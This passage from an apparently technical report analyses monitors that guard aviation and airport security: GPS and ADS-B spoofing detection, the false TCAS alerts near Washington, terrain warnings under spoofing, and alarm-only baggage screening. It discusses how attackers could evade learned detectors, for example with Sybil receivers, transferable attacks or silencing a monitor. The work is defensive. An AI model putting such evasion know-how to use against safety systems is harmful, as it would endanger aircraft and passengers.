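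*GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* covers satellite navigation, which none of those attacks involved. It reports on 30 student pilots at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, who flew a simulated Cessna 172. Seven were beginners, 14 had a private licence, and nine had a commercial licence or an instructor rating. Each flew three scenarios. In one, false distances and headings gradually led towards the wrong airport. In another, a false speed and heading pointed to the wrong runway during an approach in poor visibility. In the last, the displayed speed fell to zero after take-off.

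The students took 46.7 seconds on average to respond. At 110 knots, a reasonable speed for this aircraft, that is about 1.4 nautical miles of flight. The beginners averaged 52.3 seconds, the middle group 46.9 and the most experienced 42.0. Among more experienced students, the false data also less often misled the pilot or led to a loss of control. But all the students seemed to assume at first that an instrument had failed, so a quick response did not mean they had recognised spoofing.

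The difference in response times is less certain than the researchers suggest. They report a highly significant result, but they compare it with a critical value of 7.71. That value is for a test with 1 and 4 degrees of freedom, whereas comparing 30 pilots in three groups gives 2 and 27. Smith and colleagues also warn that response times are unreliable when a simulator's controls differ from those the pilot is used to.

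The scenarios were unrealistic in ways that could have made the students' task either easier or harder. The researchers could not falsify the moving map, so a student who compared it with the other display could discover the deception. They also removed all alarms, backup systems and air traffic control, any of which might have helped. Two of the three scenarios also altered the indicated airspeed, which an aircraft normally measures from air pressure, not GPS. Those two may test how students handle a faulty speed display more than how they handle spoofing.

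No participant in these three studies had a learned detector, so none of the studies tests a monitor and its user together. A direct test would give some crews no monitor, others a monitor that raises an alarm, and others a monitor that stays silent throughout the attack. If crews with the silent monitor took longer to question the false data than crews with no monitor, each miss would do more harm than the detection rate suggests, because the crews had taken the silence as reassurance.

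## Checking a detector against independent evidence

A second source of information can expose an attack that a detector misses, but only if the attacker has to defeat it separately. Checks within a satellite receiver can look independent without meeting this condition. As Felux, Lenders and colleagues explain in *Navigating Turbulence* (2025), a receiver with at least six satellites in view can find a faulty one by testing which combinations agree. This works when one satellite fails, because the others still point to the true position. But a spoofer can imitate all six so that they agree on a false position. Adding a second satellite system stops only simple attacks, since an attacker can easily target several systems at once.

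Two learned detectors that read the same ADS-B messages share a weakness. If a false record is identical to one that a genuine flight could produce, no detector that receives only that record can tell the two apart.

A second sensor changes the problem. Suppose ADS-B reports position x, another sensor reports position z, and a monitor raises an alarm when

|x − z| > ε

where ε allows for ordinary errors. An attacker who can change x but not z can falsify the position by at most ε plus the second sensor's own error. If ε is 500 metres and the second sensor is accurate to 100 metres, the largest undetectable error is 600 metres, even for a perfectly realistic track. An attacker who can also change z escapes this limit.

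### What each position source can confirm

| Source | What it verifies | Main costs | Where it is missing or weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary radar | An object's distance and direction | Large ground stations and their upkeep | Oceans, and low altitudes behind terrain |
| Secondary radar | The distance and direction of a transponder | Ground stations and extra radio traffic | The same places, and aircraft without a working transponder |
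| Arrival times at several receivers | Where a radio message came from | Many sites, accurate clocks and data links | Oceans, and areas with few receivers |
| Inertial sensors | Movement since the last known position | Equipment in every aircraft | Many small aircraft, and long flights without correction |
| Ground navigation aids | Distance or direction from a known station | Stations, upkeep and separate flight procedures | Oceans, remote regions and low altitudes |
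| Authenticated satellite signals | That navigation data came from the satellite operator | New receivers and their certification | Jammed areas, and aircraft with GPS-only equipment |

Primary radar detects reflections from an aircraft, so it needs no cooperation from the crew. Secondary radar sends a query to the aircraft's transponder and measures the delay and direction of the reply. The altitude in that reply comes from the aircraft, so secondary radar cannot reveal a faulty altimeter, although it can expose a forged ADS-B message that gives a different altitude. Replacing radar with ADS-B reduces costs, as Felux and colleagues note, but it also removes one of the best checks on ADS-B.

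Radar also covers aircraft that send no ADS-B messages. According to the House Oversight Committee's *The DCA Incident* (2025), the Army helicopter that collided with an airliner near Washington in January 2025 was not transmitting its position by ADS-B. Investigators were still assessing whether this made a difference.

Controllers can also locate a transmitter from the times at which its message reaches several receivers. For two receivers at distances d₁ and d₂,

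d₁ − d₂ = c(t₁ − t₂)

where c is the speed of light and t₁ and t₂ are the arrival times. Each pair of receivers narrows the transmitter's position to a curve, or to a surface in three dimensions. Three receivers are normally enough for a position on a map and four for an altitude as well. This method, called multilateration, exposes both a transmitter on the ground that imitates an aircraft and a real aircraft that reports a spoofed position. It needs very accurate clocks, because an error of one microsecond corresponds to 300 metres. If the receivers set their clocks by GPS, interference near them could disrupt the check as well as the aircraft's navigation.

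A spoofer cannot directly affect inertial sensors, but the sensors' errors grow with time. At an assumed drift of one nautical mile an hour, the calculated position could be off by five nautical miles after a five-hour ocean crossing. Many aircraft correct this drift with GPS, so an undetected false signal can corrupt the combined position. Most airliners detect spoofing and exclude GPS from that calculation, according to Felux and colleagues. However, most aircraft broadcast the uncorrected GPS position over ADS-B, so a controller may see a false position even when the crew's display is correct.

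A check can remain unavailable after the attack ends. Felux and colleagues examined 397 flights from Europe to America that spoofing had affected over the Black Sea in summer 2024. One in ten still reported severely reduced navigation performance when entering oceanic airspace, where there is no ground radar.

Ground navigation aids give an aircraft its distance or direction from a fixed station. Their signals have no authentication either, but an attacker has to falsify them separately from GPS. In 2024, interference made the GPS-based approaches to Tartu airport in Estonia unusable. Commercial flights stopped for weeks, until the airport introduced an approach that used distance-measuring equipment on the ground. Several European air navigation providers are now investing more in such equipment, which they might otherwise have phased out.

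Galileo, the European satellite system, offers some authentication to civilian users. The satellite sends navigation data with a code calculated from a secret key, and releases the key later so that the receiver can check the code. A forger cannot calculate a valid code in time, provided the receiver's clock is roughly right. This confirms the content of the message, but a receiver also calculates its position from arrival times, which an attacker can alter by recording and replaying genuine signals. Authentication also cannot stop jamming. Airliners cannot readily use Galileo's authentication because their certified equipment relies on GPS alone.

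### How receivers can check one another

*Trust the Crowd*, which Jansen, Niu and colleagues presented at the Network and Distributed System Security (NDSS) Symposium in February 2021, describes a cheaper position check called wireless witnessing. The check relies only on which receivers picked up a message. It uses the OpenSky Network's existing volunteer receivers and needs no accurate clocks.

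The system first applies three fixed rules to check that each message's values are possible, that they have not changed too quickly, and that position, speed and heading agree with one another. The fourth test, the cross-check, compares the receivers that reported the message with those that normally pick up aircraft at the claimed position. A transmitter on the ground may reach only one or two of the expected receivers. An aircraft with a spoofed GPS position reaches the receivers near its true position, which may not be the ones expected for the position it reports.

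Machine learning is useful here because no fixed list of receivers fits every message. Each receiver misses between 10% and 75% of genuine messages, depending on distance, obstacles and radio traffic. Jansen and colleagues divided European airspace into squares about 10 kilometres wide and trained decision trees on the reception patterns in each. A decision tree classifies a message through a series of yes-or-no questions about which receivers reported it. The training data contained about 133 million genuine messages from 729 receivers on one day, and at least as many simulated false ones for each type of attack.

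Single messages were too unreliable, so the researchers averaged results over several minutes. The table shows how well the cross-check detected GPS spoofing with a 10-minute average. The last column is a calculation for an aircraft flying at 800 km/h, not a result from the study.

| Angle between true and false track | Detected within an hour | Median delay | Position error after that delay |
|---|---|---|---|
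| 1° | 76% | 38 minutes | 9 km |
| 2° | 91% | 25 minutes | 12 km |
| 5° | 96% | 15 minutes | 18 km |
| 10° | 98% | 11 minutes | 26 km |
| 45° | 99% | 7 minutes | 74 km |

These delays are too long to prevent a collision in busy airspace. The cross-check also cannot detect an error that leaves the aircraft in the same 10-kilometre square. At an angle of 1°, it had still not detected about a quarter of the attacks after the full hour, when the error would be about 14 kilometres. The rule that compares position with speed and heading may react sooner, but the simulated attacks changed only the position. A real spoofer could also falsify the speed and heading that an aircraft derives from GPS.

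The detector responded much faster to false ADS-B messages because the pattern of receivers changed immediately. Jansen and colleagues also trained a single model to identify the type of attack. After half an hour, it classified 4.2% of the false ADS-B tracks as normal and 10.4% as GPS spoofing. The attacker did best by reaching several receivers but not all.

The reported false-alarm rate of 0% is weak evidence of how the detector would perform in daily use, because the researchers set the threshold at the lowest score among the genuine test tracks. If they used 1,000 tracks, as they state, a new flight of the same kind has a 1 in 1,001 chance of scoring below that threshold. At 44,000 flights a day, that is about 44 false alarms. However, the published detection rates fit a total of 394 tracks, perhaps because the researchers excluded flights with patchy coverage. With 394 tracks, the expected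 number is about 111 a day.

The researchers repeated the evaluation two days later, in colder, rainy weather, and detected slightly more of the attacks. They followed the same steps, which apparently included setting a new threshold, so the result does not show that the first day's threshold would have worked on the second day.

### Fake receivers and the need for three honest ones

An attacker can also mount a Sybil attack, joining the network with several receivers that all report the same invented aircraft. Wireless witnessing checks for honest receivers that should have heard the aircraft but did not. It does not rely on counting votes, because the fake receivers could outnumber the genuine ones. In simulations with equal numbers of honest and malicious receivers, the system's score fell immediately, much as it did for false radio messages.

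Jansen and colleagues conclude that the cross-check needs at least three honest receivers. Message loss helps explain why a small number of receivers may not be enough. If each of three receivers independently misses 75% of genuine messages, all three miss 42% of them (0.75³), so the lack of a report from any of them is only weak evidence that a message is fake. At a loss rate of 10%, all three miss only 0.1%. Averaging over many messages helps, but not if a power cut or internet failure takes all three offline at once.

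On the day of the study, at least three receivers covered 63% of the European area studied, and at least ten covered 31%. Only honest receivers count toward the requirement, so an area with three receivers fails it if an attacker runs one of them. Most of the open sea has no coverage.

The method also depends on keeping the receivers' locations secret, because an attacker who knew them could try to reproduce a normal pattern. The researchers argue that attackers cannot get the raw data needed to work out the locations. But they mapped each receiver's coverage from records of which receiver picked up which message, so anyone with similar access could learn a good deal about where the receivers are. The tests did not include an attacker who tried to reproduce a normal pattern in this way. An intruder in the network's central server could alter the reports from every receiver, however far apart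 the receivers were.

### When two detectors fail together

Suppose two detectors each miss 5% of attacks. If their misses are independent, both miss the same attack in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of cases, or 1 in 400. A common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several protective layers, makes this estimate too low. If one fifth of each detector's misses have a shared cause, the joint rate is

0.05 × 0.2 + (0.05 × 0.8)² = 1.16%

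The first term covers misses from the shared cause, and the second covers other misses that happen to coincide. The result is more than four times the rate expected if the detectors missed independently. Even if engineers eliminated every other miss, the shared cause would keep the joint rate at 1%. Finding out what the detectors have in common may therefore be more useful than improving either one.

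Two safeguards may share a cause of failure that nobody thinks of as part of the system, such as a building project. On 1 May 2025, military controllers at the Pentagon briefly lost contact with a helicopter, and controllers at the nearby civil airport ordered two airliners to abandon their landings. According to the House Oversight Committee, an Army general blamed the lost contact on a badly placed temporary antenna. Builders had put it up during construction of a new control tower. The same project had disconnected the hotline between the two groups of controllers, though ordinary telephone lines still worked.

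Deliberate attacks can make two detectors far more likely to fail together. Suppose 60% of the attacks that get past the first detector also get past the second. The original 5% miss rates no longer apply, because they came from attacks not designed to defeat either detector.

| Situation | Both detectors miss |
|---|---|
| Independent misses of 5% each | 0.25% |
| One fifth of the misses have a shared cause | 1.16% |
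| The attacker defeats the first half the time, with 60% transfer | 30% |
| The attacker always defeats the first, with 60% transfer | 60% |

The 60% figure is an illustration, because the ADS-B experiments by Luo and colleagues measured transfer by lost accuracy, not by the share of successful attacks that also worked on a second model. An attacker with copies of both detectors can attack them together, so the attack does not need to transfer from one to the other.

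If a different sensor, such as radar, replaces the second model, the attacker needs more than better calculations. Those may produce an ADS-B record that fools two models, but they cannot produce a radar echo in the right place, so the attacker must also interfere with the radar or find somewhere it does not reach. If radar covers 70% of a region and the comparison misses 5% of attacks within that coverage, 33.5% of attacks at random locations escape it, but an attacker who chooses a location without radar always escapes.

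A second model needs no new ground stations, works wherever the first one does, and can catch attacks that the first happens to miss. A second sensor adds a physical obstacle for the attacker and, where its errors are known, limits how far a false position can stray from the true one undetected. Either addition can increase the workload, because false alarms can double if the two checks have the same false-alarm rate and either can raise the alarm.

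### The false collision alerts near Washington

False alerts near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport show how investigators can use independent records to reconstruct an event. On 1 March 2025, arriving aircraft received alerts from the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) for about three hours. TCAS queries the transponders of nearby aircraft without help from the ground. It can warn pilots of traffic or issue a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend that they must follow even if a controller tells them otherwise. TCAS does not use machine learning, but like ADS-B, it depends on unauthenticated messages.

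*Unknown Target* (Longo, Ratto and colleagues, NDSS Symposium, February 2026) reconstructed the events from public recordings of radio conversations and ADS-B data. It identified ten affected aircraft, eight of which received resolution advisories. Three aircraft abandoned their landings. TCAS had broadcast 110 messages about these encounters, most of which gave the supposed intruder's distance, direction and altitude.

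Of the 110 messages, 106 gave the intruder's altitude as 2,300 feet. This altitude assumes standard air pressure, so the researchers compared it with reports from aircraft on the runway and found it was 325 to 375 feet too high that day. The corrected altitude of about 1,950 feet roughly matches the 1,800 feet they derived from a radio conversation. No pilot saw another aircraft, although visibility was good enough for visual approaches, and the controllers saw nothing on radar.

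The researchers then drew a circle around each aircraft's position, with the reported distance to the intruder as its radius. If the intruder was stationary and the distances were correct, all the circles would meet at one point, but they did not. Either the intruder had moved along with one aircraft after another, or the distances were false. Longo and colleagues considered a fast drone unlikely because of the constant altitude and the speed required. The different makes and ages of the aircraft also made an equipment fault less likely. They concluded that a transmitter on the ground had probably created a false aircraft, and called this compelling evidence of a cyberattack.

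In that conclusion, the claim about the source is well supported, but the claim about intent is weaker. The pilots' observations and the radar were independent of TCAS, so they are good evidence that the intruder did not exist. The researchers also showed in a shielded laboratory that equipment on the ground could produce a similar effect. None of this shows that anyone meant to attack the aircraft, and Longo and colleagues acknowledge that locating a source does not identify who was responsible or why.

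The FAA gave a different explanation, which Rick Larsen and Bennie Thompson, senior Democrats in the U.S. House of Representatives, described in a letter of 14 April 2025. According to the letter, the FAA analysed the radio spectrum and found that counter-drone equipment operated by the Secret Service at a nearby military site had caused the alerts. The FAA also determined that the Secret Service had operated the equipment outside the agreed limits and had not notified the agency. The letter reports ten resolution advisories, whereas eight aircraft received one in the academic reconstruction.

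At a Senate hearing in March 2025, Senator Ted Cruz blamed the false traffic alerts on improper testing by the Secret Service and the Navy. FlightGlobal reports that the acting head of the FAA confirmed his account. The Secret Service denied the allegation, according to Flying's *Cruz Reveals Cause of False Traffic Alerts*.

No later official finding seems to have replaced the counter-drone explanation, and the Department of Homeland Security does not appear to have published the results of its internal investigation. In February 2026, Longo and colleagues told their conference audience that the FAA had still given no official explanation, though its acting head had confirmed the cause in the Senate. Shepardson (2026) repeated the counter-drone explanation that month in *US government counter-drone testing disrupted DC flights in 2025*. On present evidence, this explanation is more likely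 than a hostile attack. It also fits much of the academic reconstruction, since the counter-drone equipment could have been the transmitter on the ground.

### Finding the transmitter

Longo and colleagues also developed a way to estimate a transmitter's location from the TCAS messages. Their algorithm, called a particle filter, starts with 1,000 possible locations. Each message gives a rough direction and distance from an aircraft whose position is known. The algorithm multiplies the weight wᵢ of each possible location by two measures of how well it fits:

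new wᵢ = old wᵢ × (fit with direction) × (fit with distance)

The distance measure allows for a transmitter that makes itself appear closer than it is. The algorithm gradually replaces locations that fit poorly with new ones near those that fit well. The remaining locations form a map of where the transmitter is most likely to be.

In the simulations closest to the Washington events, the median error was 855 metres. It ranged from 332 to 1,205 metres depending on how far the researchers assumed the transmitter could falsify its distance. Each simulation used two to ten aircraft encounters and took a few seconds to calculate.

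The error could be larger in practice. The researchers replaced 10% of the simulated directions with random values and called this conservative, but about 33% of the directions in the Washington data were outliers. The method also assumes a single, stationary transmitter. When the researchers simulated a moving one, the median size of the likely area grew from about 5 to 155 square kilometres, so investigators would at least have a sign that the assumption was wrong.

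For Washington, the estimated location was about 890 metres from the centre of a restricted zone around the US Naval Observatory, where the vice president lives. This fits the FAA's account of equipment at a nearby military site, but the congressional letter does not name the site. The researchers also knew about the letter, so their estimate was not a blind test.

Two aircraft encounters within 40 minutes of the first alert would have narrowed the search to an estimated 4.3 square kilometres. But that area has only a 33% chance of containing the transmitter, by the method's estimate. If the possible locations follow a normal distribution, a 95% area would be about 7.5 times as large, or 32 square kilometres. Investigators could still have started searching there while the alerts continued for another two hours.

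## Keeping protection in place when the detector fails

Radar and other independent evidence are of little use if people consult them only after the detector raises an alarm. Anyone who installs a security monitor therefore has to decide what happens if it raises no alarm during an attack, produces a wrong result, floods operators with alarms or stops working.

| Monitor for | Silent during an attack | Flooded with false alarms | Switched off | Protection that should remain |
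|---|---|---|---|---|
| False aircraft positions | A false track looks genuine | Controllers disregard warnings | The display looks as it does on a quiet day | Radar where it exists, wider spacing elsewhere |
| Navigation interference | Crews follow a false position | Crews treat warnings as routine | Only pilots' reports reveal the interference | Inertial sensors, ground aids, directions from controllers |
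| Network intrusions | The intruder keeps working | Analysts close alerts unread | No alerts arrive | Access controls, separate networks, offline backups |
| Prohibited items | The bag passes unless a screener notices the item | Queues grow and searches become hasty | Software has analysed none of the images | Screeners viewing images, explosives detection, hand searches |

A false alarm can also do harm. If a traffic display hides every track that the ADS-B detector labels as false, an attacker could remove a real aircraft from the controller's view by making its reports look false.

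### What a detector may decide by itself

A detector with little authority only adds a mark or a warning. One with more authority sets the order in which people review items, and one with a great deal of authority filters out some items so that nobody reviews them.

A useful rule is that a detector may add scrutiny but may not remove a baseline protection by itself. An attacker who silences the detector then removes only the added scrutiny. Under this rule, the traffic display could mark a suspicious track as doubtful but could not hide it until a controller or an independent source, such as radar, had confirmed that it was false.

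The rule gives less protection against a flood of alarms, because the extra scrutiny takes staff away from other work. Suppose a security lane handles 200 bags an hour and each search takes three minutes. If the software flags 5% of the bags, searches take 30 minutes of staff time each hour. If an attack or a fault raises the share to 50%, they take five hours of staff time each hour. In US screening, officers pass alarms they cannot resolve to explosives specialists, according to *Alarm Resolution Capability Management*, so a flood could also overload the staff who are hardest to replace. An airport should decide in advance when it will slow a lane down, or staff will probably shorten the searches.

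Keeping the baseline also takes staff time on ordinary days. According to CDO Magazine, David Pekoske, then head of the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), told a House subcommittee that 3.1 million passengers in a day meant well over six million images for officers to review, and that officers find constant review very tiring. At an assumed ten seconds per image, viewing six million images would take about 16,700 hours, or nearly 2,100 eight-hour shifts without breaks.

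### Image-on-alarm-only screening

Image-on-alarm-only screening saves most of this time by showing people only the images that the software flags. No person then checks the images that raise no alarm, which is what the rule is meant to prevent.

The European Commission's 2023 regulation allows software to replace the screener's view only with an explosive detection scanner. With ordinary X-ray equipment, a screener must view each image. When the scanner's own explosives alarm sounds, staff must normally screen the bag again by an additional method. An airport that replaces the screener's view with software therefore mainly loses the human search for knives, guns and other items that the explosives alarm does not cover.

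The same regulation requires explosives scanners to raise an alarm when an item in the bag prevents them from detecting explosives. The public text contains no such requirement for APIDS, although the confidential standards may include one. Without that requirement, staff could assume an image is safe when the software was unable to analyse it.

US scanners marked explosives automatically but left guns and knives for officers to find, according to Government Executive's *TSA looks to AI to enhance x-ray screenings of travelers’ luggage* (2024). Pekoske said officers would view fewer images once software could detect all prohibited items. In a two-week TSA study in Las Vegas, officers still reviewed every CT image while an algorithm marked possible threats, Airport Improvement reports.

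A demonstration at Nashville International Airport went further. The developer, SeeTrue (2026), says TSA and a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) laboratory used its alarm-only system for checkpoint screening in a "field operational assessment". The company's press release gives no detection rate, false-alarm rate, duration or number of bags, and doesn't mention whether officers viewed some unflagged images as a safeguard. Neither TSA nor DHS appears to have published its own account. The demonstration shows that US authorities are willing to try the method at a working checkpoint, but provides no evidence of how well it performs.

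At Frankfurt, staff make the final decision on items the software has flagged, but it is unclear whether they also view images without an alarm. Passenger Terminal Today reports that the manufacturer designed the software to let operators bypass routine image review, but this does not show how Frankfurt uses it.

### What people add when the software fails

The following example uses invented rates. People find 80% of prohibited items, and the software finds 90%, or 10% when an attacker has learned to evade it. Every alarm leads to a search that finds the item. Let p be the detection rate of people, q that of the software, and s the share of unflagged images that people view. If their misses are independent, overall detection is

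D = q + (1 − q) × s × p

The last column of the table gives the time needed to view the unflagged images on a day with six million images, if the software flags 5% and each view takes ten seconds.

| Unflagged images viewed by people | Detection normally | Detection under attack | Viewing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 10% | None |
| A random tenth | 90.8% | 17.2% | About 1,600 hours |
| A random half | 94% | 46% | About 7,900 hours |
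| All | 98% | 82% | About 15,800 hours |

Viewing every image raises detection by 72 percentage points during an attack but by only eight on a normal day, so an airport that judges the practice by its daily results may well abandon it.

Viewing a random tenth of bags stops few attacks, but it can reveal that the software is failing. Each item the software misses has an 8% chance of discovery (0.1 × 0.8), so the first discovery comes on average after 12 or 13 misses. The sample must be selected independently of the detector, or an intruder who alters the detector could also keep particular bags out of the sample.

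The formula assumes that people search unflagged images as carefully as they would without the software, but they may not. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies of people using automated aids and concluded that both experts and novices rely on them too much, and that training and instructions do not prevent this.

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005) that volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If software finds 90% of prohibited items, the images it doesn't flag contain only about a tenth of them. People may therefore find a smaller share of the remaining items, even if they don't trust the software at all.

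If screeners view every image but find only half of the items in unflagged ones, detection falls from 98% to 95% in normal conditions and from 82% to 55% under attack. An airport might not notice the drop in normal conditions. If screeners find only a fifth of those items, detection is 92% normally and 28% under attack. An airport that knows only how well its screeners worked before it installed the software will overestimate how much protection they now provide.

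One remedy is to show the software's marks only after the screener has decided, though this gives up much of the time saved. Another is to use threat image projection on unflagged images, which makes prohibited items seem less rare and measures how well screeners find them without help. This second remedy is impossible under pure alarm-only screening because nobody sees the unflagged images.

### Terrain warnings during satellite-navigation spoofing

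Terrain warning systems show how false alarms can lead people to disable a protection, although these systems contain no learned detector. The basic functions measure height above the ground with a radio altimeter. A look-ahead function warns earlier by comparing the aircraft's position with a stored map. IFALPA (2025), the international federation of airline pilots' associations, explains that this function receives the aircraft's position directly from the satellite receiver. Spoofing can therefore cause a false warning or prevent a necessary one.

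The most urgent warning is "pull up", which normally requires an immediate climb. FAA training slides describe a dilemma when such warnings repeat, because pilots can either ignore them or carry out mandatory evasive manoeuvres each time. Pilots cannot mute the voice or turn it down. AVweb's *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After First Release* reports that the FAA lists false terrain warnings among the signs of interference, so the same warning may indicate either real terrain or spoofing.

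OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024), which 950 pilots, controllers and other specialists helped to produce, ranks the loss of reliable terrain warnings as its greatest safety concern. It says false warnings have become so common that crews react with suspicion and delay. Some warnings continued from cruise altitude until landing. Obeying a false warning at cruise altitude is also risky because the aircraft has little speed to spare for a sudden climb. Some crews reported that their speed fell quickly into the red zone on the display.

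The climb can also endanger other aircraft. OPSGROUP cites an unnamed control centre's summary of 2,021 interference reports from January to July 2024. These included 36 terrain warnings and eight climbs that crews had not coordinated with controllers, all attributed to spoofing. According to EASA's July 2026 bulletin, "pull up" warnings take priority over traffic alerts. A false terrain warning can therefore send an aircraft towards another while suppressing the alert that would help the crews avoid a collision.

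Crews can disable the look-ahead function with a terrain inhibit switch. The GPS Spoofing Workgroup recommends this at cruise altitude if the airline has approved the procedure. Garmin's *Suspected Spoofing*, part of a manual for its cockpit equipment, also permits pilots to inhibit nuisance terrain alerts. A commercial pilot told Hunt, in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*, that crews sometimes use the switch to silence the alarms.

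This is a reasonable choice far above the highest terrain, but the crew may descend with the function still off, or the interference may continue near the ground. RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026) cites an EASA figure that a quarter of about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025 occurred during approach. Disconnecting GPS from the flight management computer does not protect the terrain warning system, which takes its position from the receiver itself, but OPSGROUP found that many pilots believe it does.

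Nobody seems to have published a count of how often crews inhibit the warnings or forget to restore them. In OPSGROUP's survey, about 70% of 1,997 respondents rated their safety concern as very high or extreme, but people with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond. Hunt also quotes the president of IFALPA, who said passengers need not worry about safety, although he feared that pilots would lose trust in their warning systems.

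Users should not have to choose between constant false warnings and no protection. A better switch would suspend only the unreliable function, show clearly that it is off, and restore it before the aircraft reaches terrain. If the position is still false at that point, the system should report that it cannot give reliable terrain warnings. Ramsey Faragher of the Royal Institute of Navigation told Hunt that designers could also filter out large jumps in position and time, stop warning systems from retaining false data, and eventually isolate the receiver from other aircraft systems.

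### Limiting what a compromised monitor can do

Separating a monitor from the system it protects keeps a compromised monitor from becoming a route into that system. A network monitor can receive a copy of the traffic over a connection that physically carries data in only one direction, so an intruder who takes over the monitor cannot send commands back over that connection. This slows the response to an attack, because the monitor cannot block it automatically and a person has to act on the alarm.

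Least privilege means giving each program and person only the access they need. A baggage detector needs permission to read an image and return its marks, but not to alter the original scan, change its own threshold or connect to the internet. Least privilege matters more when several companies supply parts of one system. In its plan for checked baggage, the TSA supports an open design that could accept third-party algorithms, and says it must strengthen its cybersecurity requirements. Competition could improve detection, but each additional supplier brings its own staff, software and update service.

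Digital signatures let a monitor reject a model that someone has altered on its way from the developer. The signature should also cover thresholds, exception lists and other settings. The monitor has to check the signature again while it runs, because the file could be altered after installation. A signature does not prevent damage from a faulty update that comes from the real supplier, as the CrowdStrike outage showed.

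### Noticing that a monitor has stopped working

If a monitor sends a heartbeat every ten seconds and staff are warned after three are missed, they learn of a crash in about half a minute. However, a detector can keep running while analysing nothing. A more informative heartbeat would include the model version, the current settings and the number of inputs analysed. If a scanner produced 1,800 images in an hour and the detector scored only 1,790, staff would know that ten images had not been analysed.

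Staff can check whether the detector still works by running known test inputs. Suppose it normally finds 90% of a set of test items, and staff run five of them each morning and take the detector out of use if it misses three or more. If the results are independent, a healthy detector would fail this test less than 1% of the time, while one whose detection rate had fallen to 10% would fail it more than 99% of the time. Five items are therefore enough to reveal a general collapse in detection, but the test cannot reveal evasion, because an evaded detector is unchanged and still finds the test items.

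A test also covers only the steps that come after it enters the system. Threat image projection, which Maguire and Dunn evaluated in an early FAA study of checked baggage, tests the operator but not the scanner or its software. To test all three together, staff must send a real test bag through the scanner and follow the alarm until someone opens the bag.

Drills can also test how people respond to alarms. In an older report on body scanners, GAO criticised TSA for relying on laboratory results that left out the people and procedures. TSA also lacked data from checkpoint drills that would have shown how well officers resolved alarms.

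### Releasing updates and going back

In a staged release, an operator first runs the new version of the detector alongside the old one without acting on the new version's results. The operator then uses the new version in a few lanes or on a few computers before extending it to the rest. This limits the damage from a faulty or malicious update but delays the improvement elsewhere.

The operator must have kept the earlier version of the detector, its settings and any compatible software, and practised the rollback before an emergency, to be able to return to that version when a new one fails. An attacker may try to force a rollback to a version with a known weakness, so the system should accept only listed versions, and someone other than the person requesting the rollback should approve it.

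### Stopping or continuing when a monitor is lost

The right default when a monitor fails depends on what it protects and how long other measures can replace it. An airport can stop a security lane, but an aircraft in flight must continue to a safe landing.

Suppose a checkpoint handles 1,000 bags an hour with alarm-only screening, and the software flags 5% of them. At ten seconds per image, viewing the flagged images takes a little over eight minutes of staff time each hour. If the software fails, viewing every image takes almost 2.8 hours of staff time for each hour's bags, so the airport needs three people who can start immediately. With only one, it can process 360 bags an hour, and the queue grows by 640 bags an hour. An airport that has already cut those positions lacks the staff to carry out its manual procedure.

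Stopping the lane preserves security but may create a crowd, which is exposed to attack. Letting bags through without the check avoids the queue but gives an attacker a reason to disable the software. A reasonable compromise is to admit fewer passengers and continue with manual viewing. The operator should set a time limit on any further reduction in screening and name the person who may approve it.

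Air traffic control usually continues with more space between aircraft. According to OPSGROUP, spoofing could prevent controllers from spacing some oceanic flights as closely as five minutes along a route and 23 nautical miles to the side. Aircraft that lose the necessary equipment often have to descend to a less favourable level. In one oceanic sector, the share of flights with GPS failures rose from 1% in January 2024 to 3% in June.

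The backup also requires staff. Of the 2,021 interference reports from the unnamed control centre, 382 concerned aircraft that needed controllers to direct them because they could not navigate by themselves. A controller can guide one such aircraft easily, but may struggle with ten at once. EASA recommends that air traffic services regularly reassess how many aircraft they can handle. It also recommends that airlines make sure backup systems are working before a flight into an affected area. If one is out of service, its replacement must not rely on satellite navigation.

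A backup that works on most days can fail in bad weather. According to a preliminary report that Hunt describes, the crew of an Azerbaijan Airlines flight lost GPS near Grozny in December 2024, and fog made it difficult to land using radio beacons. They abandoned two landing attempts and turned back, and the aircraft later crashed in Kazakhstan. Russia's president has said that Russian air-defence missiles exploded near the aircraft, so the loss of GPS was not the primary cause. Two navigation specialists told Hunt that the aircraft would have landed in Grozny without the interference.

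### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance pairs a complex component with a simple one that engineers can test and analyse thoroughly. The complex component normally runs the system, but if a separate check detects a dangerous condition, the simple component takes over. Lui Sha described an influential version of this idea in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Engineers must prove that the check and the simple component can always prevent the unsafe outcome, without having to prove that the complex component is correct.

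The check must act early enough for the change to take effect. Suppose a learned model combines several navigation sources, while the simple component calculates a position from ground stations. Let E be the largest safe position error, e the error of the simple calculation, v the fastest rate at which the model's error can grow, Δ the time between checks and T the time needed to switch. The switch must begin when the two positions differ by more than

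E − e − v(Δ + T)

With invented values of 1,000 metres for E, 100 metres for e, 20 metres per second for v, five seconds for Δ and ten seconds for T, the limit is 600 metres. The error can grow by at most 300 metres more before the simple component takes over. A jump in the error faster than v would break this guarantee, so the system also needs a check for jumps.

The design fails if both components depend on the same false data. A backup that calculated its position partly from satellite signals would be little help against spoofing, even if engineers had verified its software thoroughly.

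Frequent unnecessary switching can also lead users to disable the system. The US Air Force's F-16 fighters carry a system that predicts collisions with the ground, takes control from the pilot at the last moment to prevent them, and then returns control. Its designers prioritized not interfering with the pilot over preventing every collision, because pilots would switch off a system that interrupted them without good reason.

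This approach suits position monitors better than baggage screening. A simple rule can compare two positions, and the learned detector can add warnings but not cancel those from the rule. No program that simple can recognise every knife, so the fallback for baggage software is a person who views the image or opens the bag.

### From discovery to recovery

Recovery involves several organisations, which need to agree on their roles beforehand. *Towards a Resilience Framework for Securing ADS-B Surveillance Systems* (2026) proposes planning detection, operational response and continuity of service together for air traffic control, and illustrates the plan with scenarios. The sequence is similar for other monitors, as an invented case at an airport with 20,000 cabin bags a day illustrates.

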